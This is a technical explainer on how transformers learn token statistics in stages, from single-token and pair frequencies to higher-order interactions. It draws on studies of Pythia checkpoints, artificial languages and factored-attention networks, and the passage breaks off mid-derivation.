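# How Transformers Learn Token Interactions in Stages, from Pair Statistics to Higher-Order Structure

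## What counts as a simple or a complex token statistic

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost every large language model, takes in a sequence of tokens and estimates which token belongs at a given position. A token is a unit of text (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) from a fixed vocabulary. During training, transformers tend to learn the frequencies of single tokens and the statistics of neighbouring pairs early, and dependencies that span many positions or involve several tokens jointly later. Researchers have seen this in models of ordinary text and in small models of artificial languages, where they can compute the relevant statistics exactly and so tell what a model has learned so far.

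Two papers from 2024 defined the order from simple to complex differently. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) ranked dependencies by the distance between tokens and found that a larger training set lets a model use more distant ones. Here "simple" means that the tokens are close together, and "early" means with less training data. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) ranked dependencies by the number of tokens that interact and found that a model keeps improving on many-token interactions after it has stopped improving on those among few tokens. In their study, "simple" means that few tokens interact, and "early" means after fewer training steps.

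### Prediction and loss

Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are missing", with one token per word. In next-token prediction, the model receives "The keys to the cabinet" and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In masked language modelling, the training procedure hides a token, such as "are", and the model predicts it from the words on both sides, including "missing".

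Both tasks use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token, averaged over many predictions and measured in nats. If the correct token is "are", a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.105 nats.

The lowest loss a predictor can reach depends on which part of the context it sees. Suppose the verb is always "is" or "are", each follows "cabinet" half the time, and the subject determines which is correct. A predictor that sees only "cabinet" cannot get its average loss below 0.693 nats, while one that sees all five preceding words can reach zero. This minimum is the conditional entropy of the next token given the context the predictor sees. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write it as H_n when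 the predictor sees the previous n tokens. H_n never increases with n, since a predictor can ignore the extra tokens.

These entropies are reference values for a model's loss. If the loss plateaus at H_1, the model has probably learned to predict the next token as well as the preceding token alone allows, and nothing more. But two quite different predictors can have the same average loss, so the better experiments also check this another way.

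### Correlation is a measurement, interaction is a term

The most basic statistic of two tokens is how often they occur together. Fix two positions, or a distance between positions, and record the probability P(a,b) that token a fills one and token b the other. With a vocabulary of V tokens this gives a V-by-V table, the co-occurrence matrix. Its large entries mostly reflect common words, which meet often by chance alone. To remove the chance meetings one subtracts the product of the separate probabilities:

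C(a,b) = P(a,b) − P(a)P(b)

This is the correlation. If "keys" has probability 0.001 at its position and "are" has 0.01 at its own, chance gives 0.00001 for the pair. A measured joint probability of 0.00004 leaves a correlation of 0.00003. (Cagnetta and Wyart give the name "co-occurrence matrix" to the table after the subtraction, so the term needs some care across papers.)

An interaction is something else. Jansma (2023), in *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*, points out that any discrete distribution without zero probabilities has the form

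P(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and the energy function E is unique up to a constant. The form comes from the physics of magnets, but nothing about it is specific to magnets. One can split E into terms, each of which depends on a small group of tokens, and such a term is an interaction. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, defines the order of a distribution as the smallest k for which the logarithm of P is a sum of terms with at most k variables each. Order two means that pair terms suffice, and order three or more means that they do not. In a physical system at equilibrium this number also describes the mechanism, the forces that act among the parts. A corpus has no forces, and for text the energy function is only a way to describe the distribution.

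Two tokens can correlate without interacting. Suppose three variables s1, s2 and s3 (called spins in physics) each equal +1 or −1, and the energy has one term for the pair s1, s2 and one for the pair s2, s3, both of strength 1. No term links s1 and s3, yet the average of s1·s3 is 0.58 because each tends to agree with s2. Long chains of such interactions carry correlation over long distances. For example, near the phase transition of the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet, interactions between neighbouring spins produce very large correlations between distant ones, according to *Topological Information Data Analysis* (2019). A strong correlation between tokens fifty positions apart therefore doesn't prove that the energy function links them directly.

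### Three tokens that interact while no pair correlates

The opposite case matters more for the learning of language. Imagine three-token product reviews. The first token is "very" or "not", the second is "good" or "bad", and the third is a smiling or a frowning face. "Very good" and "not bad" go with the smile, "not good" and "very bad" with the frown. Write +1 for "very", "good" and the smile, and −1 for their opposites. The face then equals the product of the two words. Some noise makes the rule a tendency:

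P(s1,s2,s3) = exp(J·s1·s2·s3) / Z

The energy has a single term, which involves all three tokens. At J = 1, each of the four sequences that obey the rule has probability 0.220, and each of the four that break it has probability 0.030.

"Very" and smile occur together in two sequences, one that obeys the rule ("very good", smile) and one that breaks it ("very bad", smile), so the pair's probability is 0.220 + 0.030 = 0.25. This equals the product of their separate probabilities, ½ × ½. The same is true of every combination of values at every pair of positions, so all pair correlations are zero at any J.

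A predictor built from pair statistics therefore does no better than chance. Even with both words as input, it can only add a separate contribution from each, so any weight it puts on "very" helps after "very good" as much as it hurts after "very bad". It does best by giving each face a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A predictor that uses the two words jointly gives the right face a probability of e/(e + 1/e) = 0.881 and reaches 0.365 nats. Counting pairs in more reviews does not close this gap of 0.328 nats. As J grows, the joint predictor's loss approaches zero, while the pairwise predictor's loss stays at 0.693 nats. The limit is the parity example that Pérez-Reche uses, in which every pair of bits is independent but any two bits determine the third.

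Of the six non-trivial two-input logic gates that Jansma compares, only exclusive-or and its negation hide the interaction completely from pair statistics. With AND or OR, one input alone gives some information about the output. The coding of the variables matters too. If they take the values 0 and 1 instead of ±1, the energy term J·x1·x2·x3 is still one three-variable product, but at J = 1 the correlation C(1,1) of each pair is 0.036 instead of zero. Ordinary text is probably closer to these cases, where pairs carry some of the information, than to parity. A model that uses only pair statistics can then capture part of what a three-token term produces, and its loss can fall in stages.

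Conversely, pair interactions can produce what looks like a three-body effect. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) describes three two-valued spins in which each pair has lower energy when its spins differ, though all three pairs cannot differ at once. With very strong couplings, the six sequences in which the spins are not all equal become equally likely. The total dependence among the three spins is then 0.288 nats, while the three pairwise dependencies add up to only 0.170. The interaction order is still two despite this excess, because the energy has only pair terms.

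Establishing the order of an interaction requires comparing fitted models. The pairwise model is the least structured distribution that reproduces the pair correlations measured in the data. *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* applied it to recordings of nerve cells. In *From statistical mechanics to information theory* (2010), a pairwise model of a set of biomolecules predicted the three-way correlations well, except the one among molecules 3, 4 and 5. Refitting the model with a single extra coupling for that triplet tested whether the coupling accounted for the mismatch. For text, the size of the vocabulary means such fits require a great deal of computation, so Rende and colleagues used a network instead. It has one layer of factored attention, in which the attention weights depend only on token positions, and its predictions are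 exactly those of a pairwise energy function.

### Range and order

The range of a dependency is the number of positions between the tokens involved, and its interaction order is the number of tokens in the term. The two can vary independently. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with a noun four positions back, and adding words can increase that distance ("The keys to the old cabinet in the hall are missing"). This long-range dependency is essentially between two tokens, although the rest of the phrase also matters because it makes "keys" the subject rather than "cabinet". In the reviews with the smiling and frowning faces, by contrast, three adjacent tokens have a range of at most two but an interaction that cannot be detected from any pair.

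Many of the usual statistics change range and interaction order together. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so going from bigrams to trigrams extends the range by one position and also allows interactions one order higher. Similarly, when the conditional entropy H_n falls as n grows, the added token may matter by itself or only in combination with nearer ones. A finding that models learn bigrams before trigrams therefore doesn't establish whether they progress by range, by interaction order, or by both.

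### Grammar trees

Sentences have parts within parts, and many of the artificial languages in this field imitate that with a probabilistic context-free grammar. Each rule in such a grammar has a probability and replaces one hidden symbol with a short string of other symbols. "Context-free" means that a rule applies regardless of the symbols around the one it replaces. Generation starts from a single root symbol and continues until only tokens remain, so a reader never sees the hidden symbols.

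Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, work with about the smallest tree that shows everything of interest. A root R produces two hidden symbols, Z1 and Z2, and each of these produces two tokens. With English words in place of abstract tokens it might look like this:

```
              R
           /     \
        Z1         Z2
       /  \       /  \
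  hungry  cats  drink  milk
```

The task is to predict the last token. "Drink" is its sibling, because one rule, that of their shared parent Z2, produced both. "Hungry" and "cats" are its cousins, and they affect the prediction only indirectly. They reveal what kind of phrase Z1 is, the root rule makes some kinds of Z2 more likely beside it, and Z2 in turn makes "milk" more likely than "rum". The loss has three useful reference values. A model that gives every token equal probability has a loss of ln V, which is 3.87 nats for a vocabulary of 48 tokens. The lowest possible loss is H(X4|X3) using the sibling alone and H(X4|X1,X2,X3) using the full context.

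Tokens that are next to each other in a sentence can be far apart in the tree. "Cats" and "drink" are neighbours, but the path between them runs up to the root and back down, which takes four links, while "drink" and "milk" are two links apart. Papers number the levels differently; here, level 1 is the level just above the tokens. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) explains why using the tree helps a learner. In a sequence of 16 tokens with two children per rule, a predictor that treats the context as a flat string has to consider 15 tokens, and the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length. If it could recover the hidden symbols, it would need only five variables.

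Trees also link the range of an interaction to its order, as a very small grammar shows. Its root produces A A or B B with equal probability. A produces "++" or "−−", and B produces "+−" or "−+", again with equal probability. The first two tokens together reveal whether the hidden symbol is A or B, and with the third token they determine the fourth. If any one of those three is unknown, the fourth is equally likely to be + or −. Rules with only two children each therefore produce a four-token interaction that cannot be detected from any pair or triple of tokens. In the random grammars that Cagnetta and Wyart study, single cousins correlate with the last token, though more weakly than siblings do, so a learner has a signal to start from.

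### Training time and training-set size

"Later" can mean after more training steps or with a larger training set. To study the effect of training steps, an experimenter trains one model on a fixed dataset and records the test loss along the way. In a synthetic experiment by Rende and colleagues, the dataset holds 25,600 sequences and each step uses 256 of them, so the model completes one pass, or epoch, in 100 steps and then trains on the same sequences again. To study the effect of training-set size, P, the experimenter trains a separate model on each of several datasets of different sizes, ideally until it stops improving, and plots the final loss against P. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues do this with slices of TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories.

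Both kinds of curve can show a plateau and then a drop, but the causes of the delay differ. On a fixed dataset, the statistic may be present from the start, and the optimiser has not yet exploited it. With too few examples, the data do not give a reliable estimate of the statistic. The error in estimating C(a,b) from P examples shrinks as 1/√P, and a correlation smaller than that error cannot be distinguished from noise. Detecting a correlation half as strong takes about four times as many examples, and extra passes over the existing examples do not replace new ones.

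Training steps and the amount of data seen increase together when every step draws fresh samples, which is easy with an artificial language. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta use 128 new sequences per step in their main runs, so 10,000 steps amount to 1.28 million sequences. But a plateau in such a run may come from slow optimisation or from scarce data, and the loss curve alone does not show which.

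Training on a fixed dataset can also stay close to training on fresh samples for a long time. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures for 100 epochs and compared them with identical networks that saw 5 million different pictures once. After equal numbers of steps, the two groups had similar test errors until the first had nearly memorised its training set (1 per cent error on it). After that, the first group barely improved with more steps, while the second kept improving on fresh pictures. The experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show whether language models trained on a fixed corpus stay as close to those trained on fresh samples at each stage of learning.

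## Single-token and pair frequencies in the Pythia language models

The name "distributional simplicity bias" comes from work on image classifiers. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured that a network first classifies its inputs by low-order statistics, such as averages and covariances, and uses higher-order statistics only later in training. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss on a few examples at a time.) They made three artificial copies, or clones, of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest clone replaced each class with a Gaussian distribution that had the same mean and covariance as the real images, which discarded any structure involving more than two pixels at a time. They used image generators to make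 the other two, which were more realistic. They then trained identical networks on the photographs and on each clone, and tested them all on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the Gaussian clone was as accurate as the one trained on photographs, so whatever the photographs contain beyond means and covariances made no difference to accuracy in that period. The networks trained on the more realistic clones kept up for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

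The order in which a network with a single neuron learns these statistics can also be derived. The weights first align with the difference between the class means, then rotate to account for the covariances, and finally receive a correction from fourth-order statistics.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real data and testing saved copies, called checkpoints, on synthetic data. If a network relies only on means and covariances, it should classify a truck image as a bird once the image has been given the mean and covariance of the bird class. This happened to some extent. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned over 40 per cent of such edited images to the new class, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Later in training the effect faded, and accuracy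 often dropped below chance. The exception was a dataset of house-number photographs, where no network beat chance on synthetic images that kept only first-order statistics.

To extend the idea to text, Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are moments. They represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. The product of the entry for "pear" at position 1 and the entry for "apple" at position 3 is 1 if both words are at those positions and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that they occur together there. Single-token frequencies therefore correspond to the mean of an image, and pair frequencies to its covariance.

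### What the Pythia checkpoints show

Pythia is a family of language models from EleutherAI, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints from the first training steps onward. Belrose and colleagues counted single tokens (unigrams) and adjacent pairs (bigrams) in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte text collection on which Pythia was trained, and used the counts to generate two kinds of artificial text. In the unigram text, each token is drawn independently according to its frequency, while in the bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. Both are as random as those frequencies allow. The researchers then measured the cross-entropy loss of every checkpoint on 4,096 sequences of 2,049 tokens.

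For text drawn from a distribution q, the loss of a model with predictions p is

loss = H(q) + D(q‖p)

where H(q) is the entropy of the text and D, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the predictions equal q and positive otherwise. The entropies are 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram text and 2.04 for the bigram text, or 2.00 and 1.41 nats. A model that predicted from bigram frequencies alone would reach 1.41 nats per byte on the bigram text. A model that also uses longer contexts would do worse, because in this text the earlier tokens are irrelevant.

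The loss fell to a low point first on the unigram text and then on the bigram text, both between steps 64 and 256, before rising until about step 1,024. At roughly 2 million tokens per step, the low points came after about 130 to 500 million tokens. The random seed made little difference to the curves, and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start did not consistently change their shape.

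After step 1,024 the loss fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which predictions improve as the model receives more of a sequence. A sample of 2,049 tokens contains a good deal of information about the frequencies that generated it. Early in training, the largest model's loss was the same at every position. By step 1,000 it fell from earlier to later positions in the unigram sequences, and after step 8,000 it also did so in the bigram sequences. This evidence is correlational, but it means that a late checkpoint's loss on artificial text is a poor measure of how much the model still relies on pair frequencies from training.

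The low points support the view that the models learn single-token frequencies first, then adjacent pairs, then something more complex. But they don't separate the effect of the distance between tokens from the effect of how many tokens interact. Belrose and colleagues left out pairs of tokens further apart because counting them would have taken too much memory.

### Later n-grams, and a common confound

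A model's loss on bigram text can fall before the model learns bigrams. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) tracked the KL divergence between bigram frequencies and model predictions. The divergence fell while the models were still learning unigrams, because a unigram predictor is closer to the bigram distribution than an untrained model is. For left-to-right models, this accounts for a fall to about 3.86 bits, the average divergence between the unigram and bigram distributions. The divergence fell further after the predictions had begun to move away from unigram frequencies, and only this further fall was evidence of bigram learning.

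The same confound affects attempts to read n-gram statistics from a model's internal activations. The logarithm of a bigram probability splits into two parts:

log P(b|a) = log P(b) + log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]

A token's conditional log-probability given another token is the sum of its unigram log-probability and the pointwise mutual information, which is specific to the pair. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that regressions recover unigram log-probabilities best, and recover the pointwise mutual information much less well than the full conditional probability. A regression can therefore score well on the full conditional probability largely by recovering its unigram part.

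Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) conducted the broadest checkpoint study so far, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5, on words in sentences that do not occur in the training data. The correlation between model and n-gram predictions peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on for longer n-grams. As correlations with longer n-grams rose, those with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models. Even late in training, the models gave frequent words more probability than the 5-gram statistics justify.

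They also found the same order in Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers, although only in small models with 130 to 169 million parameters. Models that received about 0.5 million tokens per step generally went through the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, which received about 2 million. If the amount of data set the pace, they should have needed about four times as many steps. The number of optimisation steps therefore probably matters more, but the models also trained on different corpora, which could have contributed to the difference.

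### Why pair statistics come early

A simple model already shows why the early steps follow pair frequencies. Suppose a model predicts the next token b from the current token a with a table of numbers w(a,b), called logits:

p(b|a) = exp w(a,b) / Σ_c exp w(a,c)

The cross-entropy loss is −Σ P(a,b) log p(b|a), summed over all pairs. Gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to the negative of the loss's derivative, which is

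−∂L/∂w(a,b) = P(a,b) − P(a) p(b|a)

If all logits start at zero, every prediction is 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, and the first step is proportional to P(a,b) − P(a)/V. Now add to the model one number per token b that raises or lowers its logit after every a. Its first step is the sum over all a, P(b) − 1/V. It collects contributions from all contexts at once, so the model can fit token frequencies quickly. Once it has fitted them, p(b|a) = P(b), and the change in w(a,b) becomes proportional to

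P(a,b) − P(a)P(b) = C(a,b)

This is exactly the correlation between the two tokens.

Suppose a song uses only two words, "na" and "hey". If "na na" makes up 70 per cent of adjacent pairs and each of the other three pairs makes up 10 per cent, then "na" has a frequency of 80 per cent and "hey" has a frequency of 20 per cent.

| Pair | First step, P(a,b) − P(a)/2 | After fitting frequencies, C(a,b) |
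|---|---|---|
| na na | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| na hey | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| hey na | 0 | −0.06 |
| hey hey | 0 | 0.06 |

After "hey" the two words are equally likely, so the initial prediction of one half is already right and the first step changes nothing there. But once the model has fitted the frequencies, it gives "na" a probability of 0.8 even after "hey", which is too high, and the correlation now lowers it. The loss falls from 0.693 nats for the uniform prediction to 0.500 with the frequencies and 0.440 with the pairs.

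A transformer has many more weights than this table. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) expands the gradients of a transformer whose only hidden layers are attention layers, starting from very small weights. The leading term of the output matrix, which turns the final activations into logits, is the same expression, P(a,b) − P(a)/V. This is because the current token reaches the output matrix directly, while earlier tokens reach it only through the value matrices, which carry information between positions. The value matrices receive almost no gradient until the output matrix has grown. The attention weights, which select positions, can grow only after both of these have grown.

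The expansion quantifies this delay. With contexts of 100 tokens, one layer and a learning rate of 0.01, the coefficients of the leading terms after five steps are 0.05 for the output matrix, 0.001 for the value matrix and 0.00000035 for the attention weights. These coefficients also multiply different statistics. The value matrix's term combines pair frequencies with a measure of how often one token occurs anywhere before another, so longer-range information enters at this second stage.

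For contexts of 2,048 tokens, the proof holds for at most 28 steps of gradient descent on the full dataset, which end well before the low points in the Pythia curves. In experiments, though, Im and colleagues found that the learned weights stayed close to the predicted ones beyond the early stage.

Even among adjacent pairs, gradient descent learns some much faster than others. In text, the k-th most frequent token has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law). In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) solved the training dynamics of a bigram table with a squared-error loss and token frequencies that follow this law. Each row is learned at a speed proportional to the frequency of its token. With their step size, the row of the most frequent token is learned in one step, while the row of the token at rank 1,000 loses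 only 0.1 per cent of its remaining error at each step.

Under Zipf's law, rare tokens together contribute too much to the loss to ignore. For a vocabulary of d tokens, a fraction ε of the reducible loss remains after about ½·d^(1−ε) steps. With d = 30,000, removing half the reducible loss takes about 90 steps, and removing nine-tenths takes about 5,350. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large vocabularies, but it came close to the measured curves for a bigram model of real web text. Pairs that start with a common token are therefore learned early, while those that start with a rare one can be learned much later, possibly after some common patterns of three or more tokens. Sign descent, a simplified stand-in for the Adam optimiser, doesn't have this delay because it changes every entry of the table by the same amount per step, however rare the token. The number of steps it needs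 grows only as the square root of d.

The effect of frequency under gradient descent might also explain the Pythia results. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks are biased towards frequent patterns, which merely tend to be ones that low-order statistics describe well. A pattern's frequency and its length in tokens are hard to separate in a corpus, since a trigram can never be more frequent than the bigrams inside it. The gradient expansion gives a reason for the learning order that doesn't depend on frequency alone, because information from earlier tokens has to pass through more weights. But the expansion doesn't apply to Mamba and RWKV, which learn in the same order, so it can't be the whole explanation. Artificial languages allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can set a pattern's frequency and length separately.

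### Why counting stops near pairs

The obvious next step would be to repeat the Pythia experiment with trigrams, 4-grams and so on. The number of possible n-grams is V^n, however, and it soon exceeds any corpus. For a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the size that Rende and colleagues use for TinyStories, and a corpus of one billion tokens, the figures are:

| n | Possible n-grams | Average occurrences of each |
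|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 100,000 |
| 2 | 10⁸ | 10 |
| 3 | 10¹² | 0.001 |
| 4 | 10¹⁶ | 0.0000001 |

A full table of trigram counts at four bytes each would take 4 terabytes, and a table of 4-gram counts would take 40 petabytes. Storing only the n-grams that occur solves the memory problem, but many n-grams, including some bigrams, are still too rare for their frequencies to be estimated reliably. Kunstner and Bach estimate that with 30,000 tokens, drawn independently under Zipf's law, the rarest token follows itself once in 10⁹ tokens. That estimate seems to leave out the constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. Including it gives a figure closer to once in 10¹¹.

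*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the practical limit for n-gram models at n = 4 or 5. It illustrates what a short window loses with "London is the biggest city in", where a trigram model predicts the next word from "city in" alone. Belrose and colleagues built 3-gram and 4-gram text from a subset of the Pile. Neither loss curve fell and then rose, though the 3-gram curve flattened at about the stage where the unigram and bigram curves began to rise. The 3-gram and 4-gram curves are harder to interpret than those two. If a three-token context occurs only once in the subset, a 4-gram model always continues it with the token that followed it there. Where this happens repeatedly, the generated text copies real passages, including the higher-order structure that it should lack.

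Michaelov and colleagues computed n-gram scores up to n = 5 by looking up only the word sequences they needed and using shorter ones when the corpus had no match. This method scores each word in an existing sentence, but the 5-gram scores often come from shorter sequences, so they are weak evidence about five-word dependencies. Rende and colleagues sampled their clones from trained networks that limit the interaction order, so they didn't need to count n-grams.

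## Four-token interactions learned by stacked attention layers

Counting n-grams quickly becomes impractical as n grows beyond two, and nobody knows the true interaction order of real text. An artificial dataset avoids both problems. Rende and colleagues defined an energy function in which tokens interact in groups of up to four, sampled sequences from it, and trained networks whose depth limits the interaction order they can represent. With such data, one can calculate the lowest loss possible at each interaction order.

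### One layer and the pairwise energy function

In an ordinary attention layer, each position collects information from the others, with weights that depend on the tokens. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", such a layer could give "keys" a large weight because it is a noun. Factored attention instead has one weight for each pair of positions, so after training, the second position gets the same weight whatever word is there.

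Suppose the token at position i is hidden. The layer gives each candidate token a the score

h_i(a) = Σ_j A(i,j) V(a, s_j)

where j runs over the other positions and s_j is the token at position j. The matrix A describes how much each position matters to each other position, and V describes how well each token goes with each other token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum.

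Now take an energy function with only pair terms, written in the same way:

E(s) = −½ Σ_i Σ_j J(i,j) U(s_i, s_j)

Here J and U are symmetric and J(i,i) = 0. To find the probability of a hidden token given the visible ones, divide the probability of the whole sequence by the sum over all candidates for the hidden position. Terms that don't involve position i appear above and below the line and cancel. Each remaining pair appears twice, as (i,j) and as (j,i), which removes the factor ½. The result is

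p(s_i = a | the other tokens) = exp[Σ_j J(i,j) U(a, s_j)] / Σ_c exp[Σ_j J(i,j) U(c, s_j)]

Rende, Gerace and colleagues showed in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* (2023) that this is exactly the layer's prediction with A = J and V = U. The layer can't capture interactions beyond pairs, because its score is a sum of separate contributions from the visible tokens. It would do no better than chance on the product reviews with the smiling and frowning faces.

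It can't represent every pairwise energy function either, because the same table U applies at every pair of positions and J only scales it. With 20 positions and 20 tokens, A and V have 400 entries each, while separate tables for the 190 pairs of positions would have 76,000 in total.

Within this family, the match also extends to training, because the masked-language-modelling loss of a factored layer is the same as the pseudo-likelihood loss that physicists use to estimate couplings from samples. These estimates converge to the true values as the number of samples grows. In a test with 3,000 sequences of 20 tokens, one factored layer reached the lowest possible loss and recovered J. One layer of ordinary attention did not reach that loss. Three ordinary layers came closer, but there is no simple way to read the couplings from their weights. When Rende and colleagues gradually mixed position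 and token information back into the attention weights, the loss was lowest with the two fully separated.

### A second layer and the three-token term

To go beyond pairs, Rende and colleagues put a second factored layer on top and squared the output of the first. At each position j, the first layer produces one number for every vocabulary entry b:

u_j(b) = Σ_k A1(j,k) V1(b, s_k)

The network squares these numbers and adds the original token through a skip connection, a path that carries a layer's input around the layer:

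z_j(b) = [s_j = b] + u_j(b)²

The bracket is 1 if the token at position j is b and 0 otherwise, and it is always 0 at the hidden position. The second layer has no squaring:

h_i(a) = Σ_j A2(i,j) Σ_b V2(a,b) z_j(b)

The square of a sum contains the product of every pair of its terms, so u_j(b)² contains products of contributions from two visible tokens, s_k and s_l. Substituting gives

h_i(a) = Σ_j A2(i,j) V2(a, s_j) + Σ_k Σ_l T(i,k,l) W(a, s_k, s_l)

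with

T(i,k,l) = Σ_j A2(i,j) A1(j,k) A1(j,l)

W(a,c,d) = Σ_b V2(a,b) V1(b,c) V1(b,d)

(The published formula for T repeats the index k in the last factor, where the expansion requires l.) The first sum is the earlier pairwise score and comes from the skip connection. The second sum links the hidden token to two visible tokens at once, as in the conditional probabilities of a three-token energy function.

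Two layers are enough for the product reviews. We code the two words as s1 and s2, each +1 or −1, so that the smile goes with s1·s2 = +1. At the hidden third position, the first layer can compute s1 + s2 and s1 − s2 among its numbers. Their squares are 4 and 0 if the signs agree, and 0 and 4 if they differ. The second layer can then add half of the first square to the score of the smile and half of the second to the score of the frown. The right face always scores 2 points more than the wrong one, which gives it a probability of e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881, the best possible prediction at the noise level of the earlier example.

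Each additional squared layer doubles the maximum number of visible tokens multiplied together in one term. The last layer is not squared, so n layers allow up to 2^(n−1) visible tokens per term. Including the hidden token, the maximum interaction order is 2^(n−1) + 1.

| Layers n | Squarings | Visible tokens in one term, at most | Interaction order, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
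| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 | 33 |

An appendix to the paper gives the order as n + 1, which agrees with the expansion only for one and two layers.

The rule sets an upper limit on interaction order, but a network within that limit may still have too few weights to represent a given distribution. For 20 positions, A1 and A2 have 800 entries between them, while an unrestricted table T(i,k,l) would have 8,000. Skip connections keep lower orders available. In a three-layer network, for instance, the second layer receives both single tokens and products of two tokens. Squaring their sum multiplies single tokens by these products, so a term can contain three visible tokens. Together with the hidden token, they form an interaction of order four.

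### Training on four-token data

The experiment's artificial language has a vocabulary of 10 tokens and sequences of length 20. To set the strength of the interaction among positions i, j, k and l, Rende and colleagues drew 200 random lists of 20 entries, each 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The strength is the number of lists that have a 1 at all four positions. They built the corresponding table for the vocabulary the same way.

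On average, 200 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 82 lists have a 1 at four given positions, with a standard deviation of about 7. Any four positions therefore interact about as strongly as any other four, whether they are adjacent or far apart. This lets the experiment test interaction order with almost no influence from range, which n-gram studies cannot do.

Unlike the product reviews, these data contain some structure that a pairwise model can fit, because the variables are 0s and 1s instead of ±1. The published energy function also includes terms with repeated positions, which reduce to interactions among fewer tokens.

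The researchers drew the 25,600 training sequences by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one token from its exact distribution given the rest. They trained networks with one, two and three factored layers by SGD, with an initial learning rate of 0.1. For comparison, they fitted models with unrestricted tables for pair interactions and for three-token interactions to the same data. The losses of these models serve as benchmarks for the best pairwise and three-token approximations, and the energy function itself gives the lowest possible loss.

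The one-layer network settled at the loss of the best pairwise fit, the two-layer network at the loss of the best three-token fit, and the three-layer network at the lowest possible loss. The three-layer network's loss plateaued twice before reaching that minimum, first at the loss of the best pairwise fit and then at the loss of the best three-token fit.

The layers also began to change at different times. Rende and colleagues measured the average squared difference between each layer's weights and their initial values. The optimiser updated all the weights at every step, but only the last layer changed appreciably at first, as the loss approached the first plateau. The second layer changed next, and the loss fell to the three-token level. The first layer began to change near the end of training, before the loss reached its minimum.

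The weight measurements support the view that the network uses only pairwise interactions at the first plateau. Only the last layer's weights had changed by then, and that layer's direct contribution to the score is pairwise. The one-layer network, which can represent only pairwise interactions, stopped improving at the same loss.

The plateaus in this experiment can't be due to a lack of data, because the model later reached the full four-token fit by training longer on the same training set.

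### Why the earlier layer waits

To explain why the last layer moves first, Rende and colleagues analysed a simpler network with two layers. Each token is a single real number with mean zero, and the network always predicts the first one, x0, from the others. The loss is half the squared error. Write a_j for the second-layer weight on position j and B(j,l) for the first-layer weights. The prediction is

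y = Σ_j a_j (x_j + λ_j²), with λ_j = Σ_l B(j,l) x_l

where j and l run over the visible positions. Let e = x0 − y be the error, and let E[…] denote an average over the data. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, the weights change at the rates

da_j/dt = E[e (x_j + λ_j²)]

dB(k,l)/dt = 2 a_k E[e λ_k x_l]

The first layer's rate has two factors that can keep it small. One is a_k, so the first layer hardly moves until the second layer has grown. The other is λ_k, which is a sum of first-layer weights, so if the first layer is exactly zero, it stays at zero whatever the second layer does.

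The second layer has no such obstacle, because the skip connection gives it direct access to the tokens. When all weights are zero, a_j changes at the rate E[x0 x_j], the correlation between the hidden token and token j. A similar correlation drives the early learning of a bigram table once the table has fitted the token frequencies.

As long as the first layer stays at zero, the second obeys

da_j/dt = h_j − Σ_m C(j,m) a_m

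with h_j = E[x0 x_j] and C(j,m) = E[x_j x_m]. The solution converges exponentially to a = C⁻¹h, the best prediction that a weighted sum of the visible tokens can make. It depends only on pair correlations, and it corresponds to the first plateau.

What happens next depends on whether a small first-layer weight grows or shrinks from there. Let e0 be the error of this best pairwise predictor. For small B, the first layer's equation becomes

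dB(k,l)/dt = 2 a_k Σ_m B(k,m) M(m,l), with M(m,l) = E[e0 x_m x_l]

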